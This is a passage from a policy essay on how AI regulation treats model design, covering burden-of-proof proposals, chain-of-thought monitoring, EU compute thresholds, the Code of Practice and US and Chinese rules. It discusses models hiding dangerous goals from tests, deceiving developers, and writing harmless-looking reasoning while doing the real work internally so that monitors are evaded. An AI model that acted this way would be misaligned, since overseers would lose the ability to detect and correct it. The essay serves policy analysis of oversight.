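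Some precautions should apply equally to understandable and opaque models. A thief who steals the weights of a dangerous model of either kind may be able to retrain it and remove its safeguards, so developers should protect the weights of both with the same care. The difference matters more if the danger is that the model will deceive its developer, because engineers who can follow its reasoning are more likely to notice.

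Defenders can also argue that the rules should reward safer designs in the assessment after a model crosses the threshold rather than at the threshold itself, because at that point nobody has checked the developer's claim that the design is safer. The 2023 proposal allows this, since its controllability assessment could extend to the internal causes of a model's behaviour. Good evidence of control might then move a model from the level where the developer should not release it to the level where release with safeguards is possible.

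Such credit could be valuable because tests alone give weak evidence about rare failures. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit of acceptable risk at a one in 10 million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If somebody seriously attempted such an attack with the model once a century on average, the safeguards could fail in no more than one attempt in 100,000 to stay within that limit. By a standard statistical rule, n independent trials without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The developer would therefore need about 300,000 realistic trials without a failure, and even these would not cover an attacker who invented a new method. If the developer could also show from the model's internal workings why it will not assist an attack, the case might be convincing with far fewer trials.

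The size of the credit would influence what companies build. Suppose an understandable design costs an extra $20 million to develop and the standard safeguards cost $30 million. If the regulator requires every company to have all the safeguards, the company with the understandable design spends $20 million more than its rival. If the regulator accepts that the design makes $25 million of those safeguards unnecessary, that company spends $5 million less than its rival.

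## The argument that rules should favour designs people can inspect

A regulator that gives credit for an understandable design still lets a company keep an opaque one and add more safeguards. Some researchers consider this too lenient. They argue that if nobody can show a design to be safe, the rules should push its developer towards a different design, and that a regulator who stays neutral ignores the most important difference between the two.

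The argument is that inspection can find dangers that tests miss. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 models pass every test a regulator has, but 50 of them have a dangerous goal that the tests failed to reveal. If engineers cannot follow how the models work, each licence carries a 5 per cent risk of approving a dangerous model. If they can, and they find four out of five hidden goals, they will reject 40 models, leaving 10 dangerous ones among 960, or about 1 per cent. A regulator that accepted a risk of at most 2 per cent would license the models that passed inspection and refuse the opaque ones, although both did equally well in the tests.

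These figures are invented, but tests have misled people about real systems. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told the US Senate about programs for the board game Go that were rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. An average player could beat them with an unusual but legal style of play that would not have troubled a human opponent. Thousands of ordinary games had not revealed the weakness.

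### Putting the burden of proof on developers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, considers the opacity of current models a departure from normal engineering. For most of AI's history, researchers built systems from parts they understood, much as aeronautical engineers do, and could usually predict whether a change would improve the result. Developers of deep neural networks instead make quintillions of small adjustments to a huge circuit until it performs well. They can inspect every part of the finished circuit without understanding how it works. Russell added that large language models may be forming their own objectives, and that nobody has a way to find out what they are.

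*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) argues that developers should have to demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe before releasing them, as makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants do. Since "safe" is too vague to prove, Russell would start with a few red lines. A developer would have to prove that its system will not copy itself, break into other computers, reveal classified information or defame real people. If a system crossed a red line, the authorities would remove it from the market. For a model that anyone can download, this would mean removing every copy, so each copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down.

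Russell's rule would affect architectures very differently, even though it names none of them. A developer can prove that a simple program never opens a network connection, but not that a large language model will never write something false and damaging about a living person. Read literally, the rule would take every current chatbot off the market until its maker found a better method or a better design. Russell expects the rules to encourage more research into making AI predictable and controllable, and calls this an important side effect.

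In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, go further and describe what should replace opaque models. They argue that mathematical proof is the only dependable way to control a system more intelligent than people, because no system, however intelligent, can prove something false, and a cheap, simple machine can check a proof. They would let neural networks discover useful methods, then have AI rewrite those methods as ordinary programs that come with proofs that they are safe. They expect that the powerful systems people actually use will generally not be neural networks, because the workings of language models look too messy to verify.

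Their policy resembles drug approval, except that enforcement would be automatic. Society would agree on safety standards, and the law would require makers of powerful chips to build hardware that refuses to run any program without a proof that it meets those standards. AI companies would pay for safety research, just as drug companies pay for clinical trials because they cannot sell a drug without them. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, asked Congress for a less technical version in 2023, in which a developer would get a licence only by proving its systems "safe, secure, and ethical".

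The weak point is the standard that programs would have to meet. Engineers can precisely specify a rule that nobody can enter a computer without a password. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that "don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder to specify, and suggest starting with computer security, privacy and critical infrastructure. AI has become far better at finding proofs since they wrote, which helps with proving that a program meets a specification but not with deciding what the specification should be. A chip that blocked all unproven programs would also block many harmless ones.

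Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal also thinks developers should carry the burden of proof. Bengio testified beside Russell at the hearing recorded in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, and asked for licences that would oblige developers to assess and reduce harm. Bengio also wanted much more safety research, because existing methods were not demonstrably safe. In a 2024 article in Science, Bengio, Russell and more than 20 co-authors wrote that developers of the most capable models should have to show that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. If LawZero succeeds, a regulator that refused to license an opaque agent could point its developer to an alternative.

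### Keeping models that reason in text

Russell, Tegmark and Omohundro want to move away from today's models, but other researchers want to preserve one feature of them, their visible reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), who include Bengio and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this reasoning gives people a rare chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave, and that developers could lose this chance by changing the architecture. For these researchers, keeping the current design could therefore improve safety.

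Their explanation is based on how a transformer passes information along. As the model works on one token, information moves only from the first layer to the last. To return a result from the last layer to the first, the model must write a token, which it then reads as part of its input. If a model has 100 layers and each can do one step of reasoning, a problem with 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before will take at least ten passes, so the model must write down intermediate results at least nine times. A monitor can read these notes, and people can usually understand them because models learn to write from human text, although nothing guarantees this.

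A latent reasoner avoids this limit and could take all 1,000 steps without writing a word.

Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend that developers measure how well people or programs can monitor a model's reasoning, and consider the results when deciding whether to train or release it. Developers "might consider whether to proceed with a novel model architecture" that lacks readable reasoning. If they release such a model, they should explain the decision in its system card, the public document that describes a model and its tests.

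Korbak and colleagues address this advice to companies and do not ask for a law. They would accept slightly less readable reasoning in exchange for a dramatic improvement in a model's aims, and they warn that firm commitments to preserve readable reasoning in its current form could rule out better safety methods. They also suggest studying hybrid models that do some reasoning internally and some in text. The advice may not stay useful for long, because newer models can do more without writing anything down. However, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that developers can train models to keep their reasoning informative.

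A regulator who turned this advice into a requirement could easily exclude the designs that Tegmark and Omohundro want. A program that carries a proof of its own safety has no chain of thought, so it would fail a rule that required a written one, even though engineers could understand it far better than they understand any transformer. Both camps agree that people should be able to inspect powerful AI, but one would inspect the written reasoning and the other the proof, so a rule written for one camp's designs could block the other's.

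### What the EU gained by being less neutral

The case against neutrality also has support from legal scholars. In *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (2025), Atte Ojanen of the think tank Demos Helsinki and the University of Turku examined whether neutral wording makes the EU's AI Act last longer. Ojanen analysed nine policy documents that mention technology neutrality or future-proofing, including the final Act, the European Commission's first draft, a joint paper by the French, German and Italian governments, and statements from industry and civil society. The paper compared how each document described neutrality, then considered how neutrality affected the Act's definition of AI, its treatment of risk and its enforcement.

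When lawmakers extended the Act to general-purpose models, they set special duties for all such models and stricter ones for the largest. The three governments and several industry groups protested that the Act was supposed to regulate applications, not the technology itself. Ojanen agrees that the additions partly breached neutrality, but concludes that they greatly widened the Act's scope and that it would have been severely outdated without them. Ojanen judges a provision mainly by whether it broadens or narrows what the law can reach as technology changes.

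This conclusion is one scholar's reading of nine documents, and the Act was too new for anyone to measure how well it had lasted. Ojanen says its durability will depend on enforcement. The additions cover models because they are general and large, whatever their architecture. They are good evidence that a law can benefit from naming a technology, but they don't show that officials can choose the right design.

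Ojanen also reverses the usual argument about lock-in by claiming that neutral rules can strengthen the dominant technology. The article cites a Finnish government study for this and gives no example from AI, but Arthur's example illustrates the reason. A rule that treated both techniques alike would leave A's early lead intact. If transformers already have the chips, engineers and customers, equal treatment will not give any of these to a rival design that people can understand. Ojanen therefore thinks regulators can and should steer developers away from opaque systems, which might mean moving away from ever larger neural networks that nobody can explain.

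Marco Almada of the University of Luxembourg argues that a technology-neutral law is a law that delegates, because the legislature leaves somebody else to decide whether and how the technical details matter. The argument comes from a doctoral thesis, *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence* (2024), which is the longest part of a critique of neutrality that also includes the paper *Two dogmas of technology-neutral regulation* (2024). *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, also by Almada, applies the argument to the AI Act and examines who receives the delegated power and what safeguards limit its use.

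For example, a parliament might require "effective human oversight" of powerful models without mentioning architecture. A standards committee then has to define the phrase. Requiring that a person be able to read the model's reasoning would exclude latent reasoners, while requiring only an off switch would allow them. Either way, the committee chooses between designs, and voters may never hear about it. According to Ojanen, the AI Act leaves much of this work to private standards bodies in which industry has a strong influence.

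In *Of contestation and magic* (2026), published in the newsletter AI, Law, and Otter Things, Almada writes that people on all sides think neutrality is desirable but disagree about what it requires. Lawmakers can therefore endorse neutrality without settling that disagreement. None of this proves that rules should favour inspectable designs, but it weakens the objection that such rules would bring politics into a previously technical decision. A preference that lawmakers state openly is also at least easier to challenge than an unstated one.

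Some neutral laws may already disfavour language models, if officials take the wording seriously. In *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, Ludvigsen (2025) compares these models with the security duties in EU law and finds many conflicts. Ludvigsen argues that symbolic AI, which follows human-written rules and answers only within them, would avoid most of the weaknesses, though both kinds of AI have trouble with duties to trace how a system reached a result. Part of the argument is out of date, because it relies on early studies of the programming assistant Copilot to conclude that language models could write only the simplest code, and current models can write far more than that. A rule-based program also cannot replace a language model in most of the work people now give language models.

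### Rules that force a new technology

If no satisfactory design exists yet, a law can require companies to develop one. Lawyers call a law technology-forcing if it sets a standard that current products cannot meet, gives a deadline, and lets companies work out how to comply. The classic example is the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, in which the US Congress required carmakers to cut emissions of carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons by 90 per cent by the 1975 model year, and of nitrogen oxides by 90 per cent by the 1976 model year. The carmakers said they could not meet these deadlines.

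The Environmental Protection Agency at first refused to give carmakers more time. In 1973 a federal appeals court, in International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus, told the agency to reconsider. It then allowed an extra year but set interim limits strict enough that most American cars of the 1975 model year had catalytic converters, which turn harmful exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Lead ruins a converter, so the agency also made filling stations sell unleaded petrol. Congress later postponed the final limits again and relaxed the one for nitrogen oxides. The full hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980, five years late.

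The law worked, although more slowly and less completely than Congress had planned. It also allowed more than one design. Honda met the original 1975 limits for carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons with an engine that burned fuel more cleanly and needed no converter. If Congress had required converters, Honda would have had to fit one anyway.

An AI law could follow the same pattern. It might include a rule, announced now and taking effect in four years, that developers of models that can plan a serious cyberattack must explain from the models' internal workings why they will not do so. Companies would then know that opaque designs had a limited future, and investors would have a reason to fund alternatives now. This would help a design like Arthur's technique B, because buyers who expect A to become illegal will give less weight to A's early lead.

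But Congress had two advantages that an AI regulator lacks. Inspectors could measure the gases from an exhaust pipe, and chemists already knew that a catalyst could clean them. No comparable instrument measures how well people understand a model, and nobody knows whether companies could comply within four years. If none could do so by the deadline, the government would have to give way, as Congress repeatedly did, or stop the release of such models.

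### Choosing the wrong property

The main objection to all these proposals is that regulators may choose the wrong property and then make it permanent. In the 1980s, for example, Britain and Ford hoped to reduce pollution with lean-burn engines, which save fuel by mixing it with extra air. In 1989 the European Community adopted limits for small cars that in practice required three-way catalytic converters. These converters remove nitrogen oxides properly only when the engine mixes fuel and air in almost exact proportion, so lean-burn engines could not use them. The limits reduced pollution, but they also led carmakers to largely lose interest in a more fuel-efficient engine, even though the limits did not name any device.

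With AI, the danger is greater because the property is harder to define. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) warns that rules based on technical stand-ins go out of date, cover too many systems or too few, and encourage companies to switch to methods that cause the same harm but fall outside the rule. It uses the legal scholar Dan Burk's term "perverse innovations" for products that obey the text of a rule but defeat its purpose. A requirement for readable reasoning would encourage such products, because a company could train its model to write harmless-looking reasoning while doing the real work internally. If inspection then found only one in five of the 50 dangerous models instead of four in five, 40 would remain among 990. The risk would be 4 per cent, close to the 5 per cent without inspection, but the regulator might still believe it was 1 per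 cent.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers should hold back and let judges adapt existing law case by case, because nobody can forecast technology well enough to justify early legislation, and because such legislation risks regulatory capture. This approach would avoid locking in a bad choice. However, courts usually act after somebody has been harmed, and Russell and Bengio worry about harms that would leave no chance to correct the law.

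Whether strict rules hold back innovation in general is a separate dispute. CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026) reports critics' view that EU rules discourage investment and slow technological development, while Bradford's *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) argues that stricter digital rules need not do so. Even if Bradford is right, a strict rule could still direct innovation towards the wrong design.

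Supporters of inspectable designs have a better reply, which is to change the requirement. The rule could require strong evidence that people can predict and control the model, and accept readable reasoning, a mathematical proof or a tested account of the model's internal workings as evidence. A latent reasoner could then qualify if its developer had a reliable method of reading its internal states. The law could also give any preference for a particular kind of evidence an expiry date. Ojanen mentions such sunset clauses as a way to make legislators reconsider a rule as technology changes. However, a company that takes five years to develop a design needs some confidence that the rules will still accept it, and *LLMs Meet the AI Act* warns against revising the law too often.

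Supporters can add that waiting may also lock in a bad design. If opaque designs spread for five years while officials gather evidence, companies will build products and tools around them, their staff will build careers on them, and a later rule will face the same resistance that now protects the transformer. A temporary preference for readable reasoning might cause little disruption while most leading models still reason in text, but far more once they have stopped. This is a good argument for acting early, provided that the preference expires and that inspectors check whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answers.

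A burden of proof does not help safer designs if no powerful design can meet it. The rule would then work as a ban, at least for a time. Russell, Bengio and Tegmark are prepared to accept that for the most advanced systems. In October 2025 all three signed a Future of Life Institute statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. People who regard the danger from superintelligence as remote will think the same burden of proof gives up a great deal just to encourage better engineering.

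## What current AI rules say about model design

No AI law in force requires the kind of proof Russell wants, and none defines the models it covers as transformers. Any advantage that current rules give transformers comes from details, such as what a threshold measures or what a developer must hand over. A provision is neutral if it applies equally to every design. It is tied to language models if it assumes that a model reads or writes text, and open if it accepts another method that achieves the same result. The EU has published far more detailed wording than the United States or China, so most of the evidence here comes from EU rules.

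### Which models the EU covers

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, meaning models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The definition mentions self-supervised training (learning by prediction, as language models do) only as an example. It is neutral about model design, but a developer can't tell from it whether a particular model qualifies as general-purpose.

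The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10²³ because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) on a large amount of data. It chose language because it thinks language gives a model a wider range of abilities than any other kind of output.

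The second half of this rule is tied to language models, though not to transformers. Text diffusion models and latent reasoners write text, so they count just as transformers do. The laboratory world model doesn't count because it works from camera images. The guidelines give the similar example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations solely to simulate weather or physical systems, which falls outside the rules. The neural-operator model from Accelerated Understanding would probably fall outside them too, unless it proved good at many unrelated tasks.

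There are exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech writes text and may exceed the threshold, but it does not count because it does a single job. A model that writes no text can still count if it is exceptionally general. The Commission thought it was not feasible to list the tasks that would show such generality, so the developer of a very versatile world model has no definite test to apply.

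Much heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that figure, which may be before training ends. It must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models before release, restrict access to them and fine their makers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to remove a model from the market could have a similar effect to licensing, although it is not a licensing requirement.

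A company can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The company bears the burden of proof, and the duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The evidence may include benchmark scores or forecasts based on how smaller versions performed, but the maker of a new architecture may have few smaller versions to forecast from.

The guidelines also bar a company from citing its precautions to keep a model out of the systemic-risk group, an argument that would help safer designs. The company can still use those precautions later to meet its duties. The Act does allow a company to argue that a model poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". A developer might claim that being understandable is a characteristic of the design, not a precaution, but the guidelines do not settle whether it is.

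### What a tenth of the compute changes

For an ordinary transformer, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. A model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs

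6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

A transformer trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations is above both the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and the 10²⁶ threshold that California, New York and Illinois use. If a new architecture reached the same ability with a tenth of the compute, it would fall below the state threshold but still be a fifth above the EU's. To fall below both, it would have to use less than a twelfth of the transformer's compute.

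The EU margin is small enough for measurement error to matter. The European Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations might in good faith report 9.5 × 10²⁴ and stay below the 10²⁵ threshold.

The formula works only for large transformers that use every parameter to process every token. Under the guidelines, developers of any architecture can instead count the operations in each training step, or calculate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, each chip's top speed and the share of that speed it achieves. With 20,000 chips running at half their top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, the transformer would take about 140 days to train and the efficient design about 14.

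The EU measures training compute in floating-point operations, which are calculations with numbers such as 3.07, while California also counts calculations with whole numbers. On a literal reading, a model trained entirely with whole numbers would have no training compute under the EU rules.

An efficient new design may therefore be exempt, but so may an efficient transformer. Many large transformers use only some of their parameters for each token, and a trillion-parameter transformer that used a tenth of them would also need only about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The exemption may not last, because the Commission can add a model that falls below the threshold to the systemic-risk group if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

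The arithmetic is much less favourable to a design that uses extra computation to be safer. Suppose an understandable architecture needs ten times as much compute as a transformer of equal ability. A transformer trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations falls outside the systemic-risk group, but the understandable model needs 3 × 10²⁵ and is presumed to be in it. To get out of the group, its developer would have to contest that presumption, which the transformer's developer would not need to do. The developer would have good evidence, since a model that performs no better than a transformer outside the group is unlikely to be among the most advanced.

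### Revising the threshold

Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technological advances, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The threshold should fall if a better algorithm makes small training runs dangerous, but rise if cheaper hardware brings dozens of unremarkable models above it.

Political pressure has been towards raising the threshold, which France and Germany wanted in order to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). By April it had still not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ in the following months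 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶, the efficient design in the example would avoid the heavier duties in the EU as well.

Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, object to the threshold on principle. They call it "a significant shift away from technological neutrality" and doubt that training compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, sign of risk. They also warn that parts of the Act "risk locking in specific technological and business configurations". Unlike the critics' argument about architecture, the paper is mainly about the AI supply chain, which the Act divides into companies that make models, companies that build products from them and organisations that use the products. Its technical examples are smaller specialised models, fine-tuning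 and distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). All of these can produce a capable model without a huge training run, so they show that the threshold may miss risky models, but not that it keeps out new architectures. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project but are not responsible for its conclusions.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for systemic-risk models only in general terms. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns them into ten commitments on safety and security. The group included advocates of strict rules, such as Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups, and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair who co-wrote the 2023 licensing proposal.

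Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Other companies can comply through "alternative adequate means". The Commission expects these companies to explain why their methods are good enough, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. It may also ask them for more information and more access to their models, because it will understand their methods less well. A developer with an unusual design can therefore choose not to sign, but it would have more to explain and would probably still have to compare its methods with the Code's.

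The provisions most relevant to design are of all three types.

| Provision | What it asks for | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.2 | Tests that suit the model and the risk, such as question sets, simulations or trials with people | Neutral |
| Measure 4.1 | Levels of risk defined by what models can do | Neutral |
| Commitment 6 | Protection against theft, unless a freely downloadable model is more capable | Neutral |
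| Measure 5.1 | Precautions that suit the model and withstand attack | Open |
| Measure 6.2 | Listed security measures, or others that achieve the same objectives | Open |
| Measure 3.5 | Access to chains of thought for outside evaluators, where they exist | Tied to language models, but conditional |
| Measure 7.1 | The system prompt and the topics the model should refuse | Tied to language models |
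| Appendix 2 | Lighter duties for models no riskier than an accepted one | Neutral in wording, but easier for familiar designs |

Measure 7.1 is the measure most obviously tied to language models. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions a company gives a model before any user writes to it. The laboratory world model has no system prompt and cannot refuse a topic, and the measure makes no exception for this. But its developer could presumably write "none" in the report. Signatories also agree to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk, so a missing system prompt should not stop a release.

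The clauses on visible reasoning are more careful. Outside evaluators must get free access to a model's chains of thought "if available", so a latent reasoner does not break the Code by having none, though it would attract questions. Companies must tell the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, about changes that affect how well precautions work, for example "if the model's chain-of-thought is less legible by humans". The Code also lists a lack of explainability among the possible sources of systemic risk. It therefore slightly favours designs that people can inspect, but does not forbid others. The Commission has begun to use its powers to ask about this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about newer models becoming harder to monitor.

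A company should also summarise the features of any new architecture that greatly improves efficiency or capabilities, so that officials can tell whether the risks have changed. This adds paperwork for a successful new design, but it also lets officials learn about the design before they have to judge a second one.

Measure 5.1 allows the proofs that Tegmark and Omohundro want. Its examples of precautions include "techniques that provide high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees concerning the model's behaviour". Several other examples suit only language models, such as training a model to refuse requests or removing data that might teach it to write misleading chains of thought. None of the examples is compulsory. A developer with a proof would still have to test the model, because under the Code a guarantee is a precaution and does not replace evaluation.

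The most general provision for alternatives is recital (f), an introductory statement of principle. It applies to companies that can show "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" that are also more efficient. It is weaker than an equivalence clause, because such a method earns recognition as an advance and "consideration for wider adoption" but is not guaranteed to satisfy any particular measure. A method that made a model twice as safe at a higher cost would not meet the condition, because it would not be more efficient.

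Measure 6.2 contains an equivalence clause, but only for security. A company that cannot use a listed defence must use another that achieves the same objective and justify the change in its report. A similar clause for tests and safety precautions would give companies with new designs a stronger basis for using alternatives than recital (f) does.

### The reference-model clause

Appendix 2 is the part of the Code closest to the reference-model mechanism critics describe. It creates lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The company compares the two models separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for lighter duties on chemical weapons but not on loss of human control.

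To qualify, a reference model must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. In both cases the company must know enough about the model, including its "relevant architectural details", and have no good reason to think its risks unacceptable. Nearly all leading general-purpose models on the market before that date were transformers, so this rule created a stock of possible reference models that were transformers and had never gone through the Code's full process.

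The new model must then pass three tests. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm. The model's scores on relevant quick benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from minor differences. And it must have no known difference from the reference model, in architecture or anything else, that the company could reasonably expect to materially increase the risk.

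A new architecture can still qualify, because only differences that increase the risk count against it. Suppose a company that already sells a transformer builds a latent reasoner with the same scores. The hidden reasoning may not affect the risk from chemical weapons, so the new model could qualify for that risk. The model probably could not qualify for loss of control, because the company could foresee that staff would find it harder to notice a harmful plan. If the company instead built a model whose workings its engineers understood better, the change would be in the model's favour.

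The benchmarks could still hinder a model that cannot take written tests. The Code also requires a wide safety margin where a company is uncertain, and companies are most uncertain about designs with no history.

The clause gives established companies a further advantage. A company automatically meets the knowledge condition for its own models, and for another company's model if it has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including the weights. A start-up building its first model has no earlier model of its own to compare it with. It might use another company's open-weight model, but only if it also knew enough about how that model was built, and most start-ups know much less about the leading closed models.

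If a model qualifies for a given risk, its maker does not need independent evaluators for that risk before release, or have to give them free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company also does not have to update its report every six months. These exemptions are useful but limited. Samwald and colleagues suggest a public call of 20 business days to find evaluators, and consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Done one after the other, the call and the evaluation would take about eight weeks, roughly half as long as the four-month review in the earlier investor example. A company could also begin the search while still training the model. New testing methods may need longer, because the time allowed must account for a method's novelty.

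Companies also cannot use this route for new frontier models, which matter most to the licensing debate. A model that clearly outscores its reference does not qualify, so a more capable transformer must go through the full process, as must every new architecture. The clause mainly helps companies that release smaller, cheaper or slightly changed versions of models they already have, so it could still discourage a company from trying a new design for its cheaper products.

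### Standards nobody has written yet

The Code is a temporary measure. The Act gives companies that follow official European standards a stronger legal benefit, a presumption that they have complied. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked the standards bodies to write any for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Whoever writes them will have to decide what counts as a proper test or a sufficient precaution, the kind of delegated choice that Almada describes.

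The standards for high-risk AI systems give an idea of how long standards for general-purpose models might take. The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished. If the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work went equally slowly, the first would arrive in mid-2030. By then, the leading companies might no longer build the models it describes.

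### American state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds. All three laws require developers to disclose information but don't require them to get a licence.

California's law covers any model, whatever its architecture, that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. When a developer releases such a model, it must publish a short report that includes the languages the model supports and the kinds of output it produces. The item on languages is written for language models, but a developer whose model supports no languages can say so. A large developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise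 its assessments of catastrophic risk.

The revenue test exempts many of the companies that critics worry about from the framework requirement. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that trains a new design with 2 × 10²⁶ operations must publish the short report and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but it does not need the framework. A company with $600 million in revenue would need one for the same model. The test does not depend on a model's design, but if unusual designs come mainly from small companies, the developers of those designs will have lighter duties on average.

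California has no procedure like the EU's for contesting the threshold, so a large company with a compute-intensive design could not avoid the law by arguing that the design is safe. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature would have to make any changes.

### Federal reviews and the June order

The federal government has done more than the states to control releases, but it has published much less about its rules. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, created the voluntary reviews before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. Officials measure models' hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. Such a test can in principle be neutral between model designs, but people outside the government cannot check whether this one would suit a model that does not write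 text.

The order's terms are voluntary, but the government still stopped a release by other means. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Writing in Lawfare, Conner therefore calls the result a de facto licensing system.

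This episode is strong evidence that a developer may need the government's consent in practice, but it is almost no evidence of how officials would treat a different architecture, because both companies build language models. A 19-day delay would take up about 5 per cent of the selling time of a model sold for a year, and here it affected established companies. The secrecy of the review framework is a more serious problem for a new design.

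Some written requirements may appear soon. On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, not just the very powerful systems the name suggests, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

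Standards for internal controls could easily apply to any model design, as a rule that a safety team must be able to stop a release would. But AMI Labs and Accelerated Understanding are not among the six companies that made the December commitments, so officials who consult mainly those six may hear little about other designs.

### China's question banks

China comes closer to formal licensing, at least for services that the public can use. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023) require a provider whose service could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, regulators expect both before launch, so the filing works much like a licence. Companies and research institutes that use generative AI models only internally are exempt.

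The Measures do not mention transformers, but the tests that support them are closely tied to language. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, tells providers to prepare at least 2,000 questions for checking what a model generates. They also need at least 500 questions it should refuse and 500 it should not. Testers draw a sample from each set:

- Of at least 1,000 answers to the general questions, 90 per cent must be acceptable.
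- Of at least 300 questions the model should refuse, it must refuse 95 per cent.
- Of at least 300 questions it should answer, it may refuse no more than 5 per cent.

With the minimum sample sizes, a model can pass with up to 100 unacceptable answers, 15 answers to questions it should have refused, and 15 refusals of questions it should have answered. Testers look only at the replies, so a text diffusion model or a latent reasoner is tested on the same terms as a transformer. A model gets no credit for its chain of thought or for having an understandable design.

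The third test could exclude a cautious rule-based system that answers only when its rules cover a question. Such a system might be easy to inspect and never say anything forbidden, yet refuse more than 15 of the 300 ordinary questions. TC260-003, the 2024 technical document on which the standard builds, let providers of specialised models leave out ordinary questions on subjects the model did not cover, provided that the model refused questions on those subjects. A medical adviser of this kind could therefore pass by answering only medical questions, but a general adviser would probably fail. The laboratory world model would be exempt from the tests if its maker sold it only to laboratories for internal use.

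## Whether current tests and safety cases fit other designs

China's question sets work on any model that writes text, but they check only whether its answers are acceptable. An office that licensed the most powerful models would also need to examine what a model can do, what it tends to do, how it reasons and what happens inside it. Most tests for this were developed around transformers. Following one hypothetical applicant through a review shows which tests would still work for a different design.

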